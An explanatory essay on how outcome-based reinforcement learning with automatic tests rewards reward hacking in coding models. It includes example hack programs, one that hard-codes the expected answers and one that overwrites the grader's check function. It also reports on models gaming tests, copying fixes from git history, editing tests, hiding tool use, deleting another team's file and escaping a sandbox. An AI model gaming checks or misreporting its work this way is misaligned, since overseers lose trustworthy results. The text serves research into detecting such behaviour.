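# Why outcome-based rewards on verifiable tasks reinforce test gaming

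## How models are trained on checkable tasks, and what counts as gaming a test

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a coding or mathematics task, an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer comparison sets a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A well-known side effect is reward hacking, in which some attempts get the reward without doing the task. Training makes those attempts more likely too.

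*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides training into three stages. Pre-training on web text gives the model its general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example solutions, including worked reasoning. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which includes RLVR. By then the model already gives some behaviors a high probability and others a very low one, and these starting probabilities are its prior.

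Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, used to take a small share of the computing. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, it took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For Beam, a model that the company Reflection introduced in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training, and the model made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. Lambert estimates that today's runs use around a million training environments. No team of people can read 100 million attempts, so training depends heavily on the automatic checks.

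### One training step

A small coding task might ask for a Python function, `feb_days(year)`, that returns the number of days in February for any year of the modern calendar. The model samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, each with some reasoning followed by a program. The rollouts sampled for the same task in one training step form a group, and they differ because sampling is random.

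The verifier, the program that decides whether a rollout earns reward, then runs each submission against the tests. Here it has three of them:

```python
def check(got, expected):
    return got == expected

from solution import feb_days

passed = (check(feb_days(2023), 28)
          and check(feb_days(2024), 29)
          and check(feb_days(2000), 29))
```

A submission that passes all three tests earns 1, and any other earns 0. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, not on how the model reached it.

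Suppose the group has four rollouts. One program passes, one returns 28 for every year, one returns 29 for every year, and one has a syntax error. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0, and 0.

The training algorithm now has to turn these rewards into a change in the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the average of its group:

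$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73. Each failing rollout gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation arrives at 1.5 and −0.5, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

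The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a useful line and a pointless line in a passing program are reinforced equally. GRPO also limits how far the model can move in two ways. It stops reinforcing a change in a token's probability once that probability has moved by more than a set ratio since sampling, and a penalty called the KL term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with other tasks.

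An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of roughly the model's own size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average reward instead, so a rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. A single success among failures gets a large advantage, which increases with the size of the group. If all four programs pass, or all four fail, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, note that such a group produces no gradient apart from the KL term. In their training, they skip these groups and wait until they have enough rollouts with a nonzero advantage to fill a batch.

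Real steps are larger. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts per step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without SFT, went through 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Over that time, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gains of that size help explain why other developers adopted the recipe.

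DeepSeek-AI chose simple checks for reasoning tasks to protect against reward hacking. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for competition programming it ran predefined tests. A second, equally weighted reward went to rollouts that put their reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models, which are networks that learn to score answers, for these tasks because it had seen models hack such reward models in large-scale training. Fixed checks remove the errors of a learned scorer but not errors in the tests themselves.

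### Four programs with the same reward

Each of the following programs passes all three tests.

```python
# A: the full calendar rule
def feb_days(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 29
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

# B: every fourth year is a leap year
def feb_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

# C: the three expected answers
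def feb_days(year):
    return {2023: 28, 2024: 29, 2000: 29}[year]

# D: a new check function
import __main__
__main__.check = lambda got, expected: True
def feb_days(year):
    return 0
```

Program A is an honest solution. Program B is also an honest attempt, but it mistakenly omits the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The only century year in the tests is 2000, which is divisible by 400, so the mistake doesn't lower the score as it would if the tests included 1900.

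Program C looks up the three answers that the tests expect instead of applying a calendar rule, and it crashes on every other year. The test script loads Program D into its own running process. During loading, the program's first lines replace the `check` function with one that approves everything, so `feb_days` can return 0 for every year and still pass.

| Program | Result for 1900 | Proxy reward | True reward | Kind |
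|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full rule | 28, correct | 1 | 1 | Honest solution |
| B: every fourth year | 29, wrong | 1 | 0 | Accidental pass |
| C: three stored answers | crash | 1 | 0 | Hack |
| D: replaced check | 0, wrong | 1 | 0 | Hack |

The proxy reward is the reward the verifier assigns. The true reward is what a perfect verifier of the intended task would assign. A false positive is any wrong result that the verifier accepts, which covers B, C and D. An accidental pass is a false positive from an honest attempt, while a hack is a false positive from a rollout that exploits the verifier or the environment instead of solving the task. Test gaming is the tendency to produce hacks.

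GRPO receives only the proxy reward, so each of these four programs would get the same advantage, 1.73, if it were the only success in a group of four.

Both B and C would fail a fourth test for the year 1900, so hidden extra tests expose false positives but don't separate honest mistakes from hacks. For that, someone or something has to read the program. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench to build an environment where agents can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, as C and D do. They compared three ways of catching this: held-out tests, a language model as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. The language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved on it only minimally.

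Suppose the model samples 100 rollouts for the February task and produces 20 programs like A, 10 like B, 3 like C, 1 like D and 66 that fail. The honest success rate, the share of rollouts that really solve the task, is 20%. The hacking rate, the share that are hacks, is 4%. The average proxy reward is 0.34, and a developer who looks only at that number will think the model is much better at calendars than it is.

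Published hacking rates need careful reading because studies count different behaviors as hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts tampering with evaluation functions, but also skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from metadata near the task. Its rates range from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models from four developers.

A hack is a departure from the intended task, but a prompt doesn't always make clear what its writer intended. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's model Astra a chess game with a prompt that announced a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it in its final output. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own thinking. In five further attempts, Astra never used the engine, and it lost. These samples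 are tiny, but they are enough to show that wording matters. A model with tools could reasonably have read the first prompt as permission to use them, whereas no reading of the February task permits program D.

### Why a final answer leaves fewer openings than a program

Mathematics problems with a fixed final answer are harder to game than coding tasks. If the February example asked only how many days the month had in 1900, the verifier would compare the model's number with the stored answer, 28, and that comparison would cover the whole question. The function, by contrast, has a correct output for every year, and any list of tests samples only a few years, so programs B and C can pass the tests and still be wrong for other years.

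Hard-coding also gains a model nothing when a question asks only for a final answer, because the right answer is all the question requires. In the coding task, a lookup table can pass the tests in place of a working program, and the model can build one whenever the expected outputs appear in the prompt or in a file it can open.

Unlike a number in a box, which is only text, a program is executed. In a careless setup, it runs in the same process as its grader and can change it. Developers can prevent this by running the tests in a separate process and keeping the test files where the submission can't access them. That would stop D but have no effect on B, and it would stop C only if the model had no other way to learn the expected outputs.

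A model can still get the right answer to a mathematics problem without solving it correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but on a yes-or-no question it has a one in two chance. Faulty reasoning can also lead to the right number. A model with internet access may find the answer instead of deriving it, and NIST, the US standards institute, observed agents looking up solutions to cybersecurity challenges online. If the model can also run code while it works, and the stored answer is in the same environment, checking the boxed answer gives much less protection against gaming.

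Whether a model can game a task therefore depends more on the check than on the subject. Formal proofs are an extreme case. A proof in the language Lean is a kind of program, yet Lean checks every step of it, and He and colleagues describe this verification as "immune to spurious solutions". Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem its author had in mind, but a proof that passes proves the statement as written. Ordinary software rarely comes with a statement that exact, and its developers usually have only a description in English and a handful of tests.

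### How often current models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string by a permitted route. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face.

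The newest models from those two developers do much better on an independent test released at the start of December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents running on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports tracker results of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

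These figures compare models at one point in time and don't track a trend, though some pairs in the list suggest one. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%. The margins of error are wide, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than test gaming. Its definition includes agents that overstep a boundary, such as one that freed space in a shared cache by deleting a large file another team was still using.

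A low cheating rate may also be partly due to the model recognizing a test. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment built to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Across all of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but such a large difference between two benchmarks is a reason not to treat any single percentage as a property of the model.

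Developers still seem to face this problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the documents released with recent frontier models, which show that those models still hack. All of these rates describe finished models, after any repairs their developers made to the tests, the rewards or the models themselves, so they don't show how strongly training pushed toward hacking in the first place.

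The push toward gaming tests has several linked causes. How often do ordinary test suites accept wrong programs, giving models something to exploit? Why doesn't rewarding the end result discourage bad ways of reaching it, and does it help to reward the fraction of tests passed instead of all or nothing? Training can only reinforce a hack that has already happened, so where does the first one come from? How does comparing attempts within a group then make a rare hack common, and why would a model that learned a hack on one task use it on another? What changes when the tasks are very hard or impossible, and how much of the push comes from hacks sometimes taking less work than solutions?

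## Tests that accept wrong programs

As the February task showed, a verifier rewards every program that gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs, whatever the program does on other inputs. Coverage is how much of the required behavior the tests check. Gaps in coverage let wrong programs pass even when a model can't alter its grader.

Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a number is a perfect square, and the tests try 16, 36 and 10. The correct answers are yes, yes and no. The following program passes all three tests:

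```python
def is_square(n):
    return n % 4 == 0
```

A program meant to identify square numbers instead checks whether the number is divisible by 4. It accepts 8, which isn't a square, and rejects 25, which is. The tests fail to catch this because they include only two squares, both even, and every even square is divisible by 4. Adding either 8 or 25 to the tests would expose the error.

Between 1 and 100, this program gives 25 wrong answers: 20 for multiples of 4 that aren't squares and 5 for odd squares. A random test from that range would therefore expose it one time in four. If a program is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the error is

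$$P(\text{all miss}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Three random tests would miss the error in the divisibility program 42% of the time, and twenty would miss it 0.3% of the time. Rare errors are much harder to catch with random tests. The February program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong in only 3 of every 400 years, so testing 105 random years would miss the error about 45% of the time, although testing 1900 alone would catch it.

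### How many wrong programs get through

Tests for published programming exercises often cover too few cases. HumanEval is a widely used set of short Python problems. Expanding its tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on verifier errors.

Larger tasks have the same weakness. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real open-source Python project and writes a patch. The verifier then runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. These tests may not distinguish other good fixes from bad ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where a correct patch must convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only passwords that are already text, so 25 wrong patches without the conversion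 pass it. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%) that the original tests had accepted from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) deliberately looked for tests that accept wrong programs. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write patches meant to pass a project's tests while leaving its behavior wrong, then ran each patch against those tests. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that the tests accepted at least one wrong patch in 14 of 49 tasks (28.5%) from SWE-bench Verified and 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a public collection of training tasks.

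The current version of the audit lowers both figures. On three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks, the only patches that passed were effectively the same as the official fix, so the count is now 11 of 49, or 22.4%. The R2E-Gym count is now between 2 and 4 of 16, because Rajan hadn't stored the patches and couldn't recheck them.

The rate also depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 57.8% of the same SWE-bench tasks when it saw 30 lines of the official fix, and on 32.0% when it didn't. The original attacker's rate drops to 8.2% if only errors on inputs mentioned in the bug report count. A figure like 28.5% is best read as the result of one search, and a more persistent search would probably find passing wrong patches on more tasks.

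The wrong programs an attacker can find also differ from those a model submits when it tries to solve the task, so Rajan examined attempts that had already earned reward in public training data. In the SWE-smith collection, at least 324 of 5,016 attempts (6.5%) were wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's newer Open-SWE-Traces, at least 9 of 384 (2.3%) were. Language models made the final judgments of correctness, with no human labels. In two of the nine NVIDIA cases, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had bundled with their fix, so a patch that ignored the bug earned full reward.

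Adding tests is not a simple remedy, because a new test can wrongly reject a correct program. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close the gaps, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) finds both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, another public training set. About a quarter of the patches that passed were false positives, and on 963 of the 2,265 audited tasks, two separate AI auditors agreed that the tests rejected a valid alternative fix.

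### Why these errors don't average out

Random errors in the reward can be fairly harmless. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of short exercises with about three tests each. With a set probability, they reversed all the test results in a group, drawing new reversals each time a task came up. With reversal rates of up to 20%, average scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of those from training on clean rewards. At 30%, scores were about 2 points lower, and at 40% they dropped substantially. Given the margins of error, the true drops could be somewhat larger.

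The reason is that random errors cancel over many attempts. If each result has a probability $p$ of being reversed, a program with true reward $r$ receives on average

$$E[r'] = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

At $p = 0.2$, a right program earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of the usual 1, but right programs still earn more, so training still shifts the model toward them.

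*Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this. As long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, training drives wrong answers toward extinction, and noise mainly changes how long that takes. In the example, the difference between the two shares is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

More attempts don't cancel an error caused by a gap in the tests, because the divisibility program earns 1 every time. The condition in *Rate or Fate?* can still hold for the task as a whole, because the three tests reject many other wrong programs. But they always accept both this program and a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor either. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots of this kind.

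Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums of long decimal numbers and made the checker accept some wrong answers, either at random or by a fixed rule. The table gives the share of new sums that the trained models actually got right.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
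|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| All within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| All that contained the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered these models' scores by 3 to 6 points, while accepting every near miss lowered them by 16 and 39 points. With near misses accepted, nearly all of the models' wrong answers were close enough to pass by about step 50, so almost every rollout earned the same reward and the models had little left to learn from. Under the "python" rule, the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and their ability to do the sums collapsed.

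In a further experiment, the checker applied the "python" rule only some of the time. At 80%, training slowed greatly but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule and trained almost as well as with a clean checker. This fits the explanation that a model learns to exploit an error when the error consistently rewards the same behavior.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. Egashira and colleagues also accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides. The results were still worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

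### The same tasks with two test suites

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that were already in a test suite in actual use. Zhang preregistered the July 2026 experiment, fixing the main questions and the rules for answering them before collecting the data.

Zhang trained each model with two different rewards. One set of runs used the original MBPP tests, an average of 3.1 per task. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extension of the same exercises, with an average of 105.4 per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the random seeds and the amount of compute. Each version had 5 seeds and ran for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight rollouts. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

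Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and ran them against both suites. A task counted as leaky if some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. By this measure, 77 of the 250 tasks were leaky for the Qwen model.

During training on the original tests, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on the leaky tasks and 2.1% on the other tasks. The low-compute check before training had therefore identified most of the problem. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the check's leakiness score and the later share of false positives was 0.80. Over the whole run, false positives were 8.82% of all rollouts and about 15% of the rewarded ones.

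The Qwen model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the version trained on the extra tests, but most of that gap was measurement error. When Zhang scored both versions with the extra tests on 292 held-out exercises, the version trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

The result met the preregistered criterion that the original tests would lower the model's score on held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points. But both versions of the model improved only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a harder-to-pass version of HumanEval. The data are compatible with a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a sizable part of those gains.

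Zhang counted a rollout as a false positive if it passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. This count includes some correct programs because some of the extra tests are wrong. In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected output. For "Aaa", the expected output is 0, but the right answer is 1.

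To separate these cases, Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%) were actually wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The share was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests. The 45.9% figure for leaky tasks includes both groups, so it overstates how often the reward went to wrong code.

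| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive share of rewarded rollouts, leaky minus other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were really wrong | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Groups in which every passing rollout was a false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The last row covers only groups with at least one passing rollout. No program in these groups passed the extra tests, so all of the positive reinforcement went to false positives. If training were to make false positives more common, the effect would come from these groups.

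### Errors the models already made

The share of rewarded rollouts that were false positives didn't grow during training. In the Qwen runs it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

Zhang argues that the original tests selected errors the models were already making and that training didn't teach them new ones. To test this, Zhang sampled programs from the three untrained models for 11 tasks that had produced false positives throughout training. Each task had a typical wrong output. On 9 of the 11, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Other ways of counting give 7 or 10, so the exact number depends on the method, but most of these errors existed before training.

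The wrong programs also showed no sign of a shared trick for passing the tests. On the task with the largest persistent group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from one another. A search through the false positives of all three model families found no signatures of hacking. They looked like real attempts that contained mistakes and passed by accident.

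A model could in principle be drifting toward its wrong programs too slowly to show up in these counts. Zhang checked for this in DeepSeek-Coder and Llama by comparing how much training had raised the probability of false positives with how much it had raised that of correct programs of similar length, and found no detectable difference.

Part of the explanation is that when a group contains both a correct program and an accidental pass, both receive the same reward and training strengthens both. The equal reward gives accidental passes no advantage over correct programs, but it doesn't remove them either. On tasks where all of the starting model's passing programs had been false positives, only 14.9% of the groups with both passing and failing rollouts contained at least one correct program, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leak. Training on those groups from the false-positive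 tasks did push the model toward wrong programs, but each wrong program was useful for only one task.

These findings about the mechanism and the 47.57% figure are exploratory. Zhang's preregistered results are the comparison on held-out tasks, the difference between leaky and other tasks, and the accuracy of the check before training. Several independent observations still support selection, and the samples from untrained models are hard to explain if training created the errors.

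### Longer runs and larger tasks

Zhang's experiment used small models, short tasks and short runs. The reported counts imply 800 groups per run for 250 tasks, so each task came up only about three times per run. This gave the models little opportunity to memorize a wrong program for any one task.

A preregistered continuation doubled the training length to 800 steps, with new runs of DeepSeek-Coder and Llama and three seeds for each version. None of the 12 runs showed significant growth in the share of groups whose only passes were false positives. The share of correct programs rose, so the models were still learning.

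The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Coder, because the test could reliably have detected growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. The continuation used the same 250 tasks and does not show what larger models would do.

Some evidence from larger tasks is consistent with Zhang. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports that stronger tests lowered the training reward of a 9-billion-parameter model by 13 points. Regrading patches from the original-test run with the stronger tests lowered that run's reward by about the same amount. This suggests that the two runs produced similarly good patches and that the original tests were easier to pass.

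*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found that training with weak tests produced a less capable coding agent. One agent trained on 4,889 software tasks with their original tests, which were too loose, and another trained on the same tasks with stronger tests. The agent with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the agent with the original tests never scored above 55.5 through step 350. *CodeContests+* (2025) also reports that better tests led to better results in a controlled comparison on competition programming.

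The results probably disagree partly because the proportion of faulty tasks differed. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison needed its test suite repaired, while fewer than a third of Zhang's tasks leaked for the Qwen model. The *Arctic-SWE* system also drops a task from training once the agent seems to have mastered it. By step 250, it had dropped 40.9% of tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with stronger tests, because false successes had ended practice on some tasks the agent couldn't yet solve.

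An agent can lose useful practice when tests accept its honest mistakes, without developing a habit of exploiting the verifier.

### What a model can repeat

When tests cover too few cases, training rewards wrong programs that pass by accident from the first training step, even if the model hasn't noticed the gap. But this behavior grows only if the model can reuse it. Checking divisibility by 4 passes the three tests for perfect squares but doesn't help with a different task, such as sorting names, so training has little to reinforce unless the same task comes up many times.

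The "python" rule was different because the same behavior earned reward on every sum. Egashira and colleagues also tried rules that were harder to use. One accepted any answer within a certain length range, which the models had trouble hitting. In most settings, the checker accepted fewer than 30% of their wrong answers throughout training. Learning was slower but usually reached a similar level.

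The effect of a checker's error also depended on how common the rewarded behavior was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. In one run, the checker accepted every answer containing the phrase "let me verify", which appeared in about 6% of OLMo3-7B's initial answers and tended to accompany wrong ones. The phrase disappeared during training, and the model learned to do the sums almost as well as it did with an error-free checker. Even a perfectly consistent error doesn't always lead a model to exploit it, because the model has to produce the rewarded behavior often enough, and early enough, for training to strengthen it before the model learns to answer correctly.

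Some methods of gaming real test suites work on many tasks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark of software tasks, and confirmed that wrong patches passed the tests for 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but consisted of a table with 16 entries, one for each query in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

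Both patches exploit gaps in test coverage, as the divisibility program does. Like the lookup table in the February task, their method works wherever a model can see or guess the tested cases, not only in database or security code.

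## Grading the end result and not the route

Better tests can catch a lookup table, because it gives wrong answers on inputs that aren't in the table. A correct fix that the model copied from somewhere still passes them, because nothing is wrong with the code.

Suppose the February function belongs to a larger project and has the century bug. The model gets a bug report, a copy of the project and a command line. In one rollout, it reads the code and adds the missing rule. In another, it searches the project's history, finds a developer's fix for the bug, and copies it. In a third, it leaves the function alone and changes the test for 1900 to expect 29.

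The verifier usually runs the tests on the final code. The first two rollouts can leave identical files, so any check that depends only on the files must give them the same reward. The third also earns that reward if the verifier runs the edited test instead of a protected copy.

Training tasks often include later versions of a project by accident. Most of these tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, so the person building the task copies the whole project and resets it to the version before the fix. Most projects store their history in Git. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, resetting a Git project to an older version only moves a pointer, and the later versions stay on disk until someone prunes them.

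Models do find these leftovers. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes a model that used one Git command to display the official fix for a Django bug and then changed the function to match. On another task, the model copied the missing code from a folder of build files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a similar report, describes attempts in which the model downloaded the repaired file from GitHub.

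The same problem arises in mathematics when models guess answers. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that models often guessed answers to very hard problems without doing all the intended reasoning.

### One number for the whole attempt

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a rollout earned the reward. GRPO does not address it and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, calls this uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts. In a long rollout that fails, one wrong early command gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

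Suppose one of four rollouts on the February task tries to overwrite the test file, but the command fails because the file is write-protected. The model then writes the full calendar rule and passes. The other three rollouts do not try to change the tests, and they do not pass. The passing rollout's advantage of 1.73 applies to both the failed command and the calendar rule, so training makes both more likely, even though the command did not help the rollout pass.

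Whether the command becomes a habit depends on how often it accompanies success over many groups, not on one lucky group. The table shows the total of the advantages on the command over 100 groups, each with one passing and three failing rollouts.

| Passing rollouts with the command | Failing rollouts with the command | Sum of advantages on the command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 0 |
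| 20 of 100 | 30 of 300 | +17.3 |
| 5 of 100 | 30 of 300 | −8.7 |

When the command is equally common in passing and failing rollouts, the updates cancel out. When it's more common in passing ones, training makes it more likely even if it never helps. That could happen if the model both solves more tasks and tries more commands in rollouts where it persists longer.

The same bundling affects ordinary mistakes. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Credit from other rewards outweighs the penalty, so training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. *R³L* (2026) describes the reverse, where a mistake at the last step causes training to suppress the correct reasoning before it. Its method compares attempts that share a beginning and trains only on the part where they diverge.

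Training on an honest answer can also reinforce the reasoning that came before it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, and told it to pass the tests, even by special-casing them. The model hacked 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 examples. On new problems from the same source, the model then hacked more than it had before training. When they kept the instruction during training, the hacking rate fell.

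About half of the training examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training probably reinforced this focus on tests along with the honest answers. The same examples also made GPT-4o hack more. They made GPT-4.1 hack less because it started at a high rate, but the drop was smaller than when the instruction was left in.

The experiment used SFT rather than reinforcement learning, and it didn't include a model trained on the answers alone, which would have isolated the effect of the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack. But the experiment does show that correct outcome labels don't guarantee that a model learns honest habits.

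### Which shortcuts go with success

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) measured how shortcuts relate to success in real software repairs. An automated reviewer read the full record of each attempt by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, and flagged seven kinds of behavior. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of attempts.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
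| Writing code specialized to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Basing the patch on guesses about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Changing the test setup, such as which tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Changing tests or their expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Looking up the bug or its fix online or in other outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% |
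| Retrieving the fix itself, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The team had already removed later versions from the project histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. With these restrictions in place, the first five behaviors were associated with below-average pass rates. Retrieving the fix was rare, but the pass rate when it happened was 12.35 points above average. Looking for the fix in outside sources was associated with a slight gain.

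The table doesn't show that training would discourage the first five behaviors, because it pools all tasks, while GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. Suppose a hard task has a pass rate of 20% without a history search and 40% with one. Training would reinforce the search, although 40% is well below the overall average. A model that searches mainly when it's stuck could therefore produce the negative figures in the table and still be learning to search.

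The flags also include attempts that were not hacks. One attempt counted as test tampering because the model added a new test file for its own use, after noting that it must not modify the existing tests. The 30% figure for specialized code is not a hacking rate either.

The Qwen Team then trained a model with a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network requests, opened and edited files, and final patch. If the record matches a known pattern, such as opening the web page of the original fix, training applies a penalty to individual tokens and not just to the final result. Periodically, a model-based reviewer checks recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor.

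The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The figures for all passes are the sums of the two rows above them.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
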